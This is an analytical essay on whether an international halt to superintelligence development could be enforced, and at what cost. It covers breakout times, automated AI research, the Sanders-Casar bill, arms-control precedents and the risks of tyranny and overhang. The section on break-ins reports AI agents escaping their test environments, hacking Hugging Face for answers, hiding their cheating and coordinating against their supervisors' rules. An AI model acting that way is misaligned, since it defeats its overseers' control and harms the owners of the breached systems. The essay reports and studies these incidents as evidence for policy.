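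A halt would also make long, secret training runs more worthwhile. Rahman calculates that there is currently little point in a run longer than about four and a half months, because someone who starts later with better chips, better methods and more money will overtake it. With the slower progress he assumes under a halt, a run could usefully last about two years. A secret project could therefore use fewer chips, though each extra month would give informants and inspectors another chance to expose it.

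A government that openly leaves the halt needs only to finish building superintelligence before others can stop it. The time this takes, its breakout time, depends on how many chips it already has. At half capacity, 100,000 H100s perform about 10^20 operations a second. Suppose superintelligence takes 5 × 10^28 FLOP, about a hundred times the largest training runs known in 2025. Those chips would then need 16 years. If better methods cut the required computation by a factor of 100, the same chips would need 58 days, and a million chips would need six days.

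A real attempt would also involve preparing data and fixing failed runs, but a government could do much of that secretly before it left the halt. The later the halt starts, the worse the problem gets, because there are more chips to seize. Computing capacity grew 2.6-fold over the previous year, according to a November 2026 entry on Epoch AI's *Publications* page.

### The odds over decades

All these dangers can be combined into one rough calculation. If a halt has the same probability h of failing each year, its chance of lasting t years is

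(1 − h)^t

If a halt had a 2% risk of ending each year, it would have about a 55% chance of lasting 30 years and a 13% chance of lasting 100. A 90% chance of lasting 30 years would require a yearly risk of about 0.35%. These percentages are illustrations, since nobody has measured the yearly risk.

The annual risk that a halt collapses is also unlikely to stay constant. Suppose it starts at 1% and doubles every decade as AI methods improve. The halt then has a 49% chance of lasting 30 years, compared with 55% at a steady 2% risk, but only a 4% chance of lasting 50 years, compared with 36%. The risk could also fall if inspectors gained experience and governments came to trust the system. Bad years may cluster. For example, a war between the United States and China could end inspections just when both sides most wanted stronger AI.

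Uncertainty about the yearly risk h makes very long halts somewhat more likely than the simple formula suggests. If h is equally likely to be 1% or 3%, the chance of a halt lasting a century is 21%, although the average risk is 2%. Each year a halt survives is also some evidence that its risk is at the low end.

Governments might not notice when the risk rises. Barnett sees no clear points of no return, because nobody knows how many untracked chips are too many, or can tell before training a model what it will be able to do. Some failures are also harder to repair than others. A training method stays public once it is published, whereas inspectors can replace a subverted monitoring system.

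Yudkowsky and Soares accept that a halt can't last forever. In *Can a monitoring regime last forever?*, another online supplement to their book, they say a halt should provide decades to make human researchers more intelligent. They also expect that people studying today's models would learn enough to build much more efficient AI long before they learned enough to align it.

### Halting once AI can do the research

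Scher and colleagues wanted the halt to begin before AI could automate AI research. Companies have since made considerable progress towards automating it. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the company's agents completed, without help, 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but failed at 75% of those that involved writing complex code for running models.

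Anthropic's model Claude writes more than 90% of the company's code, and human review has become the bottleneck, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*. Anthropic also tested Claude's judgement at difficult points in real research projects. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Claude's choice of next step was at least as good as the human researcher's 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026.

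These figures don't mean that research is going ten times faster. In August, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research significantly, but it did not yet believe the work was moving twice as fast (Benzinga, *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns*, 2026). Automated researchers also use a lot of computing power. Udinmwen reports that some OpenAI researchers run up bills of $23,000 a day for coding agents, so a secret laboratory staffed by AI would, for now, need many chips. Even so, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called in September for companies to slow down voluntarily (Kahn, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, 2026).

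Automation could undo much of what the research ban achieves. If AI systems on hidden chips brought algorithmic progress back up from Rahman's 50% a year to threefold a year, a hundredfold margin would last about four years instead of ten.

Automation also means that controlling training is no longer enough. Barnett notes that a model trained on 10,000 or 100,000 chips can run on only a few. Once a model can do AI research well, or cause a catastrophe directly, anyone with a copy can use it without training anything. Running a model of a given ability also takes fewer chips over time. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* quotes an estimate, based on prices for open models, that efficiency improves about threefold a year after allowing for cheaper hardware.

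Governments cannot rely on ordering companies to delete dangerous models. The weights of the largest open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive, and ordinary training leaves copies on many machines. No known method would let one country prove to another that it had deleted every copy. If a company publishes the weights, thousands of people may download them, and Barnett thinks a dangerous model would very likely run on a cluster too small for inspectors to monitor.

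A late halt would therefore have to govern how people use finished models. Scher suggests that software could screen users' requests and the models' answers for forbidden research, or that chips could be built to run only models on an approved list. But users might disguise their requests, and similar locks on films and music have a poor record. Both measures would also have to cover nearly every cluster that could run a dangerous model, including many that the present plan does not cover.

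In August 2026, Barnett still judged existing models safe enough to keep using during a halt. But he counts a model as catastrophically dangerous if it can substantially help build a dangerous successor, or if someone could modify it to do so. The figures from OpenAI and Anthropic make it hard to be confident that no current model meets this definition. This is a strong reason to prepare controls on running models before a halt begins, even if the first version of the agreement doesn't use them. Barnett also wants governments to start locating chips now and to steer small buyers towards renting computing power from large data centres, which would leave fewer hidden clusters to find later.

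## Whether governments would agree to a halt

A halt like the one Scher and colleagues designed needs the United States and China to agree to it. In 2026 politicians began to talk openly about stopping superintelligence, but most of their proposals would let its development continue.

### From a petition to a bill

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a think tank that campaigns on AI risk, published the Statement on Superintelligence. It calls for a prohibition on building superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it will be built safely and kept under control, and until the public strongly supports building it. This amounts to a halt, because the prohibition would end once those conditions were met. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who signed the statement, counted 32,214 signatories soon after it appeared in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence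 For Now*. They included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, and Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice. The statement has no legal force and doesn't say who would judge whether the conditions had been met.

The first attempt to turn the idea into American law came eleven months later. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* describes Senator Sanders as the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary by Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, defines superintelligence in two ways. The first definition covers AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The second covers AI that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity,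 including by overthrowing the US government. The first definition would also cover AGI, which only matches people across most tasks and is well short of superintelligence.

The ban would be permanent. The bill would also pause other advanced AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules and set up a process for reviewing models, so that pause could end with alignment still unsolved. People who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face what the sponsors call "the corporate death penalty". The bill would commit the United States to seeking international agreements against superintelligence and to using tools such as export controls, but the domestic rules would not depend on those agreements.

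The bill would also ban any system with at least one of six "precursor" traits, the first of which is the ability to automate AI research. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) points out that the bill's sponsors say current models can do this, so the bill would seem to outlaw systems already in use.

Cappelletti (2026), in the Associated Press story *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, says the bill is unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress, although employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind have endorsed it. It will lapse when that Congress ends in January 2027 unless the sponsors reintroduce it. Casar has since suggested a "skinny bill" for the next Congress that would ban only recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that designs and builds better AI. He thinks some Republicans might support it.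 The bipartisan alternative so far, the Stop Rogue AI Act, is much weaker. Two House members introduced it on the day Sanders and Casar announced their plan, and Common Dreams reports that it would produce only voluntary guidelines.

### Britain and the United Nations

A British bill also seeks to ban superintelligent AI, according to *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026). But Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that ministers want common international safeguards before any dedicated AI law at home, despite pressure from Parliament.

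Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants the G20, which Britain will chair in 2027, to agree a "Manchester Compact" with four guardrails, none of which limits training or research. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists them: people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in, developers disclose risks and report incidents, independent experts can check developers' work, and AI serves good purposes and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

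But the first guardrail is demanding if read literally. *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Britain's own AI Security Institute has found "significant limitations" in current safety methods, with no reliable proof that they will work on more powerful systems. If that is right, no developer can now show that people would be able to correct a superintelligence. A government that required developers to show this before building one would in effect impose a halt, though Burnham has not proposed such a requirement.

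The UN General Assembly had heard similar appeals in September. In *Statement* (2026), FLI's president, Anthony Aguirre, welcomed a declaration by 22 countries, led by Finland and Norway, that AI must stay under human control. Secretary-General António Guterres called for "responsible pacing", and the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic asked the Security Council for common testing standards and better disclosure of incidents. Aguirre went further, calling for compulsory licences, criminal liability for executives, and a halt to the most dangerous capabilities, beginning with recursive self-improvement.

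| Proposal | Status in December 2026 | Would it stop work on superintelligence? |
|---|---|---|
| Statement on Superintelligence | Petition | It asks for a halt but binds nobody |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Introduced, not law | Yes in the United States, elsewhere only through later agreements |
| Casar's narrower bill | An idea for the next Congress | Partly, by closing one route to it |
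| British bill | Not law | Yes, in Britain |
| Declaration by 22 countries | Political commitment | No |
| Manchester Compact | Proposed for 2027 | No |

### What the break-ins changed

Much of this activity followed a series of incidents in which AI agents broke into outside systems during tests. In the largest, more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, to find answers to their assignment. Axios reports that the agents tried to hide their cheating and acknowledged to one another that they were breaking their supervisors' rules. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, says that OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice and cites the incidents as grounds for the bill.

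Anthropic and Meta have acknowledged break-ins too. Anthropic's review, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), describes four break-ins in which the company had told its models they were in a simulation, but a misconfigured test had connected them to the internet. The models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. Anthropic judged this reckless and misaligned but found no attempt at concealment.

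These incidents support part of the pessimists' case. Developers lost control of agents they were deliberately watching, and at OpenAI the agents coordinated against the rules. But the agents were trying to complete the tasks people had given them rather than pursuing a hidden long-term aim, and everyone survived. Barak could fairly count these incidents among the failures that people learn from.

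These incidents gave senators examples to use when describing loss of control. *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (Miotti, 2026) urges governments not to wait for another "warning shot". Yet a warning can also lead governments to fix only the immediate problem. When hackers, apparently using AI tools, attacked Britain's Department for Work and Pensions in November, Burnham ordered a review of government cyber defences. His government's Budget also included £500 million for testing frontier AI, AI-powered cyber defence and the protection of public services. These measures were a sensible response to hackers, but they do nothing to slow the development of superintelligence.

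### What voters say

In a poll of 2,000 American adults that FLI published alongside its statement, 64% wanted either a halt to the development of superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or a permanent ban. Only 5% favoured the status quo of fast development with little regulation. In Britain, 60% of the 2,344 adults YouGov polled for ControlAI in January 2025 supported a ban on developing "smarter-than-human" AI.

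Campaign groups paid for both polls, and the questions did not mention what a ban might cost or ask what should happen if China refused to join. The polls show that a politician who proposes a ban starts with public sympathy, but they are weaker evidence that voters would keep supporting an expensive halt for decades. The support does cross party lines. Axios notes that Sanders and Bannon have already joined in opposing data centres.

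### The American and Chinese calculation

Trump told the UN in September that "whoever wins superintelligence wins" and that the United States was leading China "by a lot". Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that he also used the speech to reject any "globalist scheme to control" AI. Trump was hosting the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, in Washington that week, and Sanders urged him to discuss a ban on superintelligence. Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, asked for a more limited agreement on basic inspections and safety standards.

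Yudkowsky and Soares argue that this attitude would disappear if leaders understood the danger. In *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, another supplement to their book, they say that people who predict cheating imagine a leader who believes AI has a 95% chance of bringing wealth and power and a 5% chance of killing everyone. Some leaders might take that gamble, but a leader who thought building superintelligence was simply suicide would want to join a treaty and help enforce it. Similarly, even North Korea has not used its nuclear weapons.

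A simple calculation shows how far this argument goes. Suppose a leader values winning the race at W, values extinction at −X, counts a halt that holds as zero, and thinks superintelligence would kill everyone with probability p. If every other country is keeping to the halt, secretly building superintelligence looks worthwhile only when

(1 − p) × W > p × X, or p < W ÷ (W + X)

With p at 5%, a leader would cheat unless extinction seemed at least 19 times as bad as winning seemed good. At 50%, extinction would only have to seem as bad as winning seemed good. So a widely shared fear of extinction would greatly reduce the temptation to cheat, even among leaders who are far less certain than Yudkowsky and Soares.

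A leader who fears that superintelligence would cause extinction may still race to build it if they expect a rival to do so anyway. Unless racing makes catastrophe noticeably more likely, staying out leaves the risk of extinction about as high and adds the risk of living under the rival. To agree to a halt, leaders have to believe in the danger and be confident that others do too and that inspectors would catch cheating. Company leaders reason in much the same way. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, quotes Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic as willing to support a pause or slowdown if others did the same.

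Chinese leaders have spoken about the dangers of AI but have not offered to stop. At Davos in January 2025, Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang warned against reckless competition between countries and said nobody should press the accelerator without working brakes. In July 2025, Premier Li Qiang proposed a world organisation for AI cooperation. A month later, the Chinese government published a plan to spread AI through the whole economy by 2030. This plan might be compatible with a halt like the one Scher and colleagues propose, which would let people keep using existing models.

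Some Chinese scientists go further than their government. Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, and Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of Baidu, signed the Statement on Superintelligence. At a meeting in Beijing in 2024, they had joined Western researchers in declaring that no AI should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval. The Chinese and US governments have also made one narrow agreement, in November 2024, when Xi and President Joe Biden affirmed that people, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither side had to give up anything it wanted, so the agreement is little evidence of whether they could agree on something that required a sacrifice.

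The United States and China have been restricting each other's access to technology. The United States has limited sales of advanced chips to China since 2022. In September 2026 its security agencies accused six Chinese companies of copying American models through distillation on an industrial scale, a practice Chinese officials reportedly defended as standard (Reuters, *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*). In October China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. These disputes damage the trust that inspections would require, but they also give negotiators something to trade, since the United States could offer China chips in return for accepting inspectors. If Chinese developers depend heavily on American models, a halt at the frontier would also leave them with less to copy, which should make American officials somewhat less afraid of losing their lead.

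### What earlier bans required

The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, is the pessimists' favourite precedent for a halt. President Kennedy feared in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, yet only nine have them today. The treaty held partly because bombs need plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which take large and conspicuous facilities to make. Allies with nuclear weapons also protected many countries, and members received help with civilian nuclear power. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and North Korea left. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that the world has gone more than eighty years without a large-scale nuclear war, and think a similar delay for superintelligence might well be long enough.

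The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is least useful as a precedent for the countries leading AI development. It protected the lead of the five existing nuclear powers by letting them keep their weapons, while an AI halt would ask the leaders to stop first. A closer parallel is the Baruch Plan of 1946, under which the United States offered to give up its atomic bombs once an international authority controlled the technology. The Soviet Union wanted the Americans to disarm before inspections began, the talks failed, and the Soviets tested their own bomb in 1949. An AI halt would have one advantage over that plan, because no country has superintelligence yet.

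The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bound the leading powers, but it had no inspectors. The United States had already renounced these weapons in 1969, when its nuclear arsenal made them seem unnecessary. The Soviet Union signed and then secretly expanded its programme until it employed tens of thousands of people. Western governments learned its true scale only after a senior scientist defected in 1989. AI work looks similar to biological weapons work from outside because it also involves small laboratories and dual-use research, which is why Scher and colleagues put so much effort into verification. Cheating on an AI halt could have much worse consequences, however, because a single secret superintelligence might cause a global catastrophe, which the Soviet programme did not do in all its years of operation.

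Human cloning seems to have stopped without a binding worldwide treaty, since the UN adopted only a non-binding declaration in 2005. After scientists announced the cloning of Dolly the sheep in 1997, many countries banned the cloning of babies, and nobody has credibly produced one since. But few people wanted a cloned child, the procedure was likely to injure it, and no army or large industry stood to gain. The incentives to build AI are far stronger. The R Street Institute's *The Sanders-Casar “Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act” is AI Authoritarianism* (2026) cites a projection of $10.3 trillion in spending on AI infrastructure between 2025 and 2032.

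These cases suggest that bans hold when few powerful people want the technology or when cheating is hard to hide. At present, a halt on superintelligence would not fully meet either condition. If leaders came to fear extinction, few of them would still want superintelligence, and monitoring chips would make cheating somewhat harder to hide.

### The case against agreeing

R Street, a free-market think tank, believes the Sanders-Casar bill would damage growth, national security and American competitiveness. The competitive harm would be greatest if the United States acted alone. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of AI companies, also objects to a unilateral ban, and to a permanent one, in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (2026). He wants an AI agency and could accept a temporary pause, even one lasting several years. He is close to supporting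 a halt, and a treaty that set conditions for ending the halt would answer much of his objection.

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), another Washington think tank, questions whether the fear of AI is justified. *Tech Panics, Generative AI, and the Need for Regulatory Caution* (2023), by Patrick Grady and Daniel Castro of its Center for Data Innovation, argues that alarm about a new technology typically grows before people understand it and fades as they get used to it, and that governments that legislate at the height of the alarm are likely to do harm. This is a reasonable warning about most technologies. But the people who make a technology do not usually share the panic about it, and Hinton, Bengio and some of the AI companies' own staff do share the alarm about AI. The earlier false alarms were also about technologies that could not have killed everyone, so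 they are weak evidence about one that might.

Yann LeCun, who shared a Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, thinks it is far too early to regulate AI for fear of superhuman intelligence. In 2023 he compared doing so to regulating transatlantic flights at near the speed of sound in 1925. He expects that today's language models will not lead to human-level AI, sees no reason why intelligence should bring a desire to dominate, and believes engineers can build safe objectives into the systems that succeed them. His comparison became less convincing in September 2026, when OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that its new model Astra might qualify as AGI. Early aircraft engineers could also learn from crashes, and pessimists say that developers of superintelligence will not be able to learn from failures in this way.

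Mowshowitz argues that people who think superintelligence is far away have little reason to oppose a ban limited to projects that might plausibly build it, because if they are right, the ban would stop almost nothing for years. This argument works for the Statement on Superintelligence but not for the Sanders-Casar bill, which would affect models that already exist.

Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser, raised a related problem with the statement. He said he would have stayed silent if it had said never to build superintelligence, but he could not see how existing research would continue under a rule of "until proven safe". Max Tegmark, who co-founded FLI, answered that campaigners were right to call for an end to child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". Ball replied that restrictions on child labour are far easier to implement. Tegmark's point is enough to defend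 a petition, but the American and Chinese governments would have to agree on what they were banning before they could sign a treaty.

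## Dangers created by enforcing a ban

A ban on superintelligence could cause harm whether it failed or succeeded. The AI researcher Nora Belrose argued this in *AI pause will likely backfire* (2023), written when GPT-4 was the leading model. She thought a worldwide ban very unlikely. If only some countries stopped, she expected alignment research to suffer, work to move to careless developers, and AI capabilities to jump when the ban ended. If governments did stop AI everywhere, she feared that the power they needed to enforce the ban would lead to permanent global tyranny.

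### Surveillance that has to widen

As training methods improve, inspectors have to monitor smaller clusters. If methods improve threefold a year, as Scher and colleagues expect without limits on research, the smallest cluster that needs monitoring would shrink from 16 H100s to a single chip in about two and a half years. At the slower rate Rahman assumes under a halt, this would take nearly seven years. One H100 cost roughly $30,000 in 2025, so inspectors would by then have to monitor small firms and enthusiasts as well as data centres, and later home computers too.

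The number of people worth watching could also grow. Scher and colleagues think that a few hundred researchers are critical to the most advanced AI today, but that millions or tens of millions of people have at least basic technical knowledge of it. The agreement they propose would let inspectors track where former AI researchers work. They also suggest that governments might explore treating a deliberate attempt to build superintelligence as a crime against humanity.

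In 2023, Matthew Barnett (not MIRI's Peter Barnett) argued from the same trends that stopping algorithmic progress would require policing what people normally regard as free speech, and that a ban lasting more than a few decades would plausibly need a global police state. He said he was uncertain about this. He also worried that the damage would outlast the ban, just as decades of communist rule still affect how people vote in eastern Germany.

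Governments have controlled dangerous technology by milder means than a police state. American law has treated information about nuclear weapons as secret from the moment of its creation since 1946, and since 1951 the government has been able to forbid inventors to publish or use their own inventions. The International Atomic Energy Agency monitors more than 700 nuclear facilities, and this has not led to a world government. But uranium enrichment has not become three times easier every year, as training a capable AI has. Cryptography is a closer parallel because anyone with a computer can work on it, and the United States stopped treating it as a munition in 1996. A ban on AI might need little more intrusion than nuclear safeguards in its first years, but a police state becomes a serious worry if the ban has to last for decades while methods keep improving.

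### Two governments in charge

Only the American and Chinese governments would have a vote at first, so they could ignore changes to the agreement that other members recommended. The agreement also allows for chips that the council could switch off remotely if it couldn't verify what they were doing.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that concentrated control of AI doesn't by itself show that a catastrophe will follow. Anyone who predicts one must also explain how the influence becomes harmful and why nobody can correct it. Both are fairly easy to explain for this council. Washington and Beijing could withhold chips from a country over an unrelated dispute. That country could not outvote them, and if it left the agreement, it would lose its large chip clusters and might face military strikes. The main protection is the two governments' distrust of each other, which helps only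 if just one of them wants to abuse its position.

The end of a halt could be more dangerous than the halt itself. *Alignment to evil* (2026) points out that governments would set the terms for restarting work, so authoritarians might capture the project that builds an aligned superintelligence. Scher and colleagues want a single monitored project in place by then, which would be an obvious target. They suggest multilateral control, narrow legal powers and openness as safeguards, but they also keep the council small so that it can act quickly, which weakens multilateral control.

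### Whether racing is worse

Scher and colleagues concede that governments could abuse their system, but argue that the present course "carries far greater authoritarianism risk". They think a private company will probably build the first superintelligence and that, if it is aligned, perhaps one to ten people will control the most powerful technology in the world. *Liberty by Design* explains why such people might be hard to resist. Today a would-be dictator depends on soldiers, most of whom would refuse to fire on civilians, and on officials, who can make any institution fail by walking out. Automated armies and ministries would remove that restraint.

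This comparison is reasonable but narrow. The one to ten people would gain power only if the superintelligence obeyed them, and MIRI expects that it would not. On MIRI's view, racing is more likely to end in extinction than in dictatorship, so the argument should mainly persuade people who are more optimistic about alignment. A halt on training would also leave existing models in use, so it would not settle disputes over how they are used. *Alignment to evil* mentions one such dispute, between Anthropic and the US military, over whether the company could forbid the use of its AI for mass surveillance of Americans.

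Let q be the chance that enforcing a successful ban leads to lasting tyranny. Let p be the chance that continuing ends in an AI takeover, and r the chance that it ends in human tyranny instead. If all these outcomes are equally bad, the ban reduces the danger only when

q < p + r

In the discussion of her essay, Belrose guessed that a ban would carry a 30–40% risk of tyranny, and put the existential risk from failed alignment at 1–2%. On those numbers, a ban makes sense only if continuing AI development also carries a risk of tyranny of around 30% or more. If the existential risk is above 90%, as MIRI estimates, a ban is worth almost any risk of tyranny. Scher and colleagues consider a 10% existential risk high enough to justify a halt, but at that level the answer depends on the risks of tyranny with and without a ban, and they estimate neither. They also don't compare the authoritarian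 risk of their plan with that of a milder treaty. They may be right that racing is worse, but the risk of tyranny from a ban could still be alarmingly high.

### War over a data centre

Belrose expected that countries that had stopped AI development would be tempted to attack those that hadn't, before they got too far ahead. She quoted Yudkowsky's advice to "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". Yudkowsky and Soares still hold that a ban needs strict enforcement, because some governments might be reckless enough to build superintelligence anyway.

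Iraq is the most worrying precedent. After the 1991 Gulf War, UN inspectors oversaw the destruction of Iraq's most dangerous weapons, and its failure to cooperate led to a bombing campaign in 1998. In 2003 the United States and its allies invaded to eliminate weapons stockpiles that did not exist. Intelligence agencies could make the same mistake about AI, since a forbidden training run can look like permitted work. Scher and colleagues' draft would allow strikes on credible evidence that a state "imminently intends" to build superintelligence, so governments would have to judge that state's intentions as well as its facilities.

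Under the draft, the council would review each attack afterwards to prevent abuse. But the council acts only by consensus, so the United States or China could block a ruling against its own attack.

The 2025 attacks on Iran's nuclear sites, two years after Belrose wrote, showed that governments will bomb facilities to stop a weapons programme. Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, but China and the United States do, so the threat of force is least credible against the two countries most able to build superintelligence. War is also possible without a treaty, since a government might attack a rival's AI project. The drafters argue that with explicit rules, everyone at least knows what would provoke a strike. This might prevent some wars, provided governments agree on the facts.

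### Weaker research and more careless developers

Belrose thought that a pause would damage alignment research by confining it to models like GPT-4. Researchers need to see a system misbehave, correct it and try again. Before GPT-3 appeared in 2020, they had nothing resembling a general intelligence to study, and she considered most of their theoretical work from that period a failure.

Later events support part of Belrose's argument. The agents that broke into outside systems in 2026 were far more capable than GPT-4, and people learned things from them that they could not have learned from GPT-4. But Belrose also found it hard to imagine how GPT-4 could be substantially more aligned, and thought training would almost surely make an AI less likely to act on a secret plan to kill people. The break-ins don't refute her, since Anthropic found no concealment in its own cases, but they do show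 that training which produces a polite assistant can still produce a reckless agent. A ban that began now would also hinder researchers less than one in 2023 would have, because they would keep today's models, and Scher and colleagues would allow exceptions to the training limits for safety evaluations.

Second, she predicted that a ban in a few Western countries would scatter the work. Illegal laboratories would rent chips abroad over the internet, the least cautious researchers would take jobs with foreign companies, and other governments would invest heavily to get ahead. According to *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, makes a similar case. It cites the chief executive of the Chinese company Alibaba, who announced a roadmap to superintelligence backed by more than $53 billion, and concludes that a one-sided moratorium would give China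 an enormous advantage.

This objection is strong against an American ban but much weaker against an agreement that includes China. Under such an agreement, most of the world's AI chips would be in monitored buildings, so inspectors would still be watching a laboratory that rented chips from abroad. Military projects would be harder to control. The draft allows less intrusive inspection of sensitive sites, and a government could use that concession to move forbidden work into its armed forces, where the public would know less about it. Illegal laboratories would probably be less careful than legal ones, as Belrose assumed, but legal laboratories can be careless too. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice that its agents had escaped.

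### A jump when the ban ends

If chips keep improving during a ban on training, developers will be able to train much stronger models as soon as the ban ends. People call this stored-up potential an overhang. Belrose assumed that the amount of computation a dollar buys doubles every two and a half years, which makes it 16 times greater after ten years and 256 times greater after twenty. She feared that developers would use the extra computation all at once, leaving no time to test each model before building the next.

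*Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* (2023), by the research group AI Impacts, reports no good precedents for overhang in several hundred graphs of technological progress. The closest was the land speed record, which barely rose from 1939 until 1963, when drivers began using jet engines developed for aircraft. The record then rose rapidly for two years, but it did not return to the old trend and soon stalled again. The US navy between the world wars may be another partial case, according to a discussion of the essay on LessWrong.

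AI Impacts suggests several reasons why overhangs are rare. Governments seldom lift a ban completely, investors and talented people leave a banned field, and the field's suppliers lose a customer and improve more slowly. A reader replied on the AI Impacts blog that AI may be different, because its bottleneck might be computing power, which keeps getting cheaper whether or not AI development pauses. This is a good objection, since few of the technologies in the historical evidence depended so heavily on one input that was improving so fast.

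The agreement's limits on chip research and production would reduce the overhang. Under Rahman's assumptions for a halt, chips would become only about 1.8 times better over ten years, while methods would become about 58 times better. The combined gain is roughly a hundredfold, equal to a little over three years of progress at the earlier rate of 4.1-fold a year. Most of the overhang would therefore come from better methods, which are harder to cap than chips.

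How fast developers use the computing power that builds up during a halt matters as much as the amount. Governments that end a halt deliberately could raise the training limits a little each year, or let only one project proceed. They could not do this if the halt collapsed because somebody cheated. Belrose similarly argued that partial bans would come under growing pressure to end as other countries caught up.

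Automated research has made her fear more plausible than it was in 2023. *An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI research* finds that if powerful AI is close, pausing improvements in software can greatly increase the maximum speed of a later takeoff, partly because developers would have more chips to run automated researchers on from the first day. The model gives an upper limit on speed, not a prediction. But companies now have AI systems that do part of the work of AI research, and a halt that let them keep their chips would leave them ready to automate more of it.

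### A temporary pause that never ends

Matthew Barnett worried that a pause might never end. In 2023 he saw a 10–50% chance of legal restrictions that would delay advanced AI by more than ten years and have no predictable end date. Governments could pass an open-ended ban, or regulate so strictly that nobody could build anything, much as American nuclear capacity has barely grown since 1990. They could also keep extending a short pause. Germany's 2011 nuclear moratorium, a response to the Fukushima accident, was supposed to last three months but became part of a complete phase-out.

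He expected the ban to be extended by default because nobody can prove that an AI isn't hiding its intentions. People who feared for their jobs would also want the ban to continue, and fear of a sudden jump would be another reason not to lift it. AI Impacts adds that when a ban is due to expire, the coalition behind it usually still exists, while the industry that opposed it has less money and influence. This tendency is often called the regulatory ratchet.

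The record is more mixed than the German case suggests. Germany had already legislated a nuclear phase-out in 2002, so the moratorium revived an old policy. In 1974, biologists paused all experiments with recombinant DNA (genetic material combined from different organisms). A conference the next year replaced the pause with strict guidelines, some of which have since been relaxed. AI companies might also resist the ratchet better than most industries, because the halt proposed by Scher and colleagues would let them keep selling existing models and use the revenue for lobbying.

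No country has imposed a general pause, so his prediction is untested, but the proposals have moved in the direction he expected. The Statement on Superintelligence calls for broad scientific agreement on safety, which could take decades, and the Sanders-Casar bill would ban superintelligence permanently. Alignment pessimists want a halt to last until alignment is solved, so for them the danger is that it would continue afterward and block the benefits of safe AI. Scher and colleagues' draft would invite all members to a review conference every three years, but either the United States or China could keep the ban in place on its own.

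An endless ban and a sudden jump could both happen, even though the jump requires the ban to end. Governments could keep extending a ban until it broke down, and whoever broke it could then use decades of better methods.

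## What is lost by delaying or giving up general AI

Even a halt that ended on time and never led to tyranny would delay any benefits of an aligned superintelligence. About 60 million of the world's 8.2 billion people die each year, and an aligned superintelligence might prevent many of those deaths. It might also make people much richer and protect them from other catastrophes. How much would be lost depends mainly on how long the halt lasts, how dangerous superintelligence would otherwise be, and whether people not yet born count.

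### Present benefits and forecasts

Some of the clearest measurements from 2026 are OpenAI's and Anthropic's figures on how much AI research their models can already do. AI also helps in other fields. For *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) used Anthropic's Claude to derive and check the algebra of an economic model and to write its simulation code. People would keep these benefits under the halt that Scher and colleagues propose.

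The largest benefits are still forecasts. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who helped make the danger from superintelligence widely known, also expects an aligned superintelligence to cure all diseases and reverse ageing. But in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he doubts that even AI close to AGI would quickly lower death rates, because new treatments need clinical trials and then more time to reach most of the world.

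Higher incomes alone are a weak reason to accept a large risk of extinction. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, imagines that AI raises economic growth to 10% a year, compared with about 2% in the United States over the past 150 years, but adds a 1% chance of extinction each year the AI runs. If the value of extra money falls slowly as people get richer, society should run the AI for 40 years, become 55 times richer and accept a one-in-three chance of extinction. If it falls faster, as economists also often assume, society should stop after four and a half years, with incomes up 57% and a 4% risk. At a 2% yearly risk, society should not start in either case. Jones says he made up the yearly risks to illustrate the trade-off. He also finds that longer lives could justify a much larger gamble, because extra years of life don't lose value the way extra income does.

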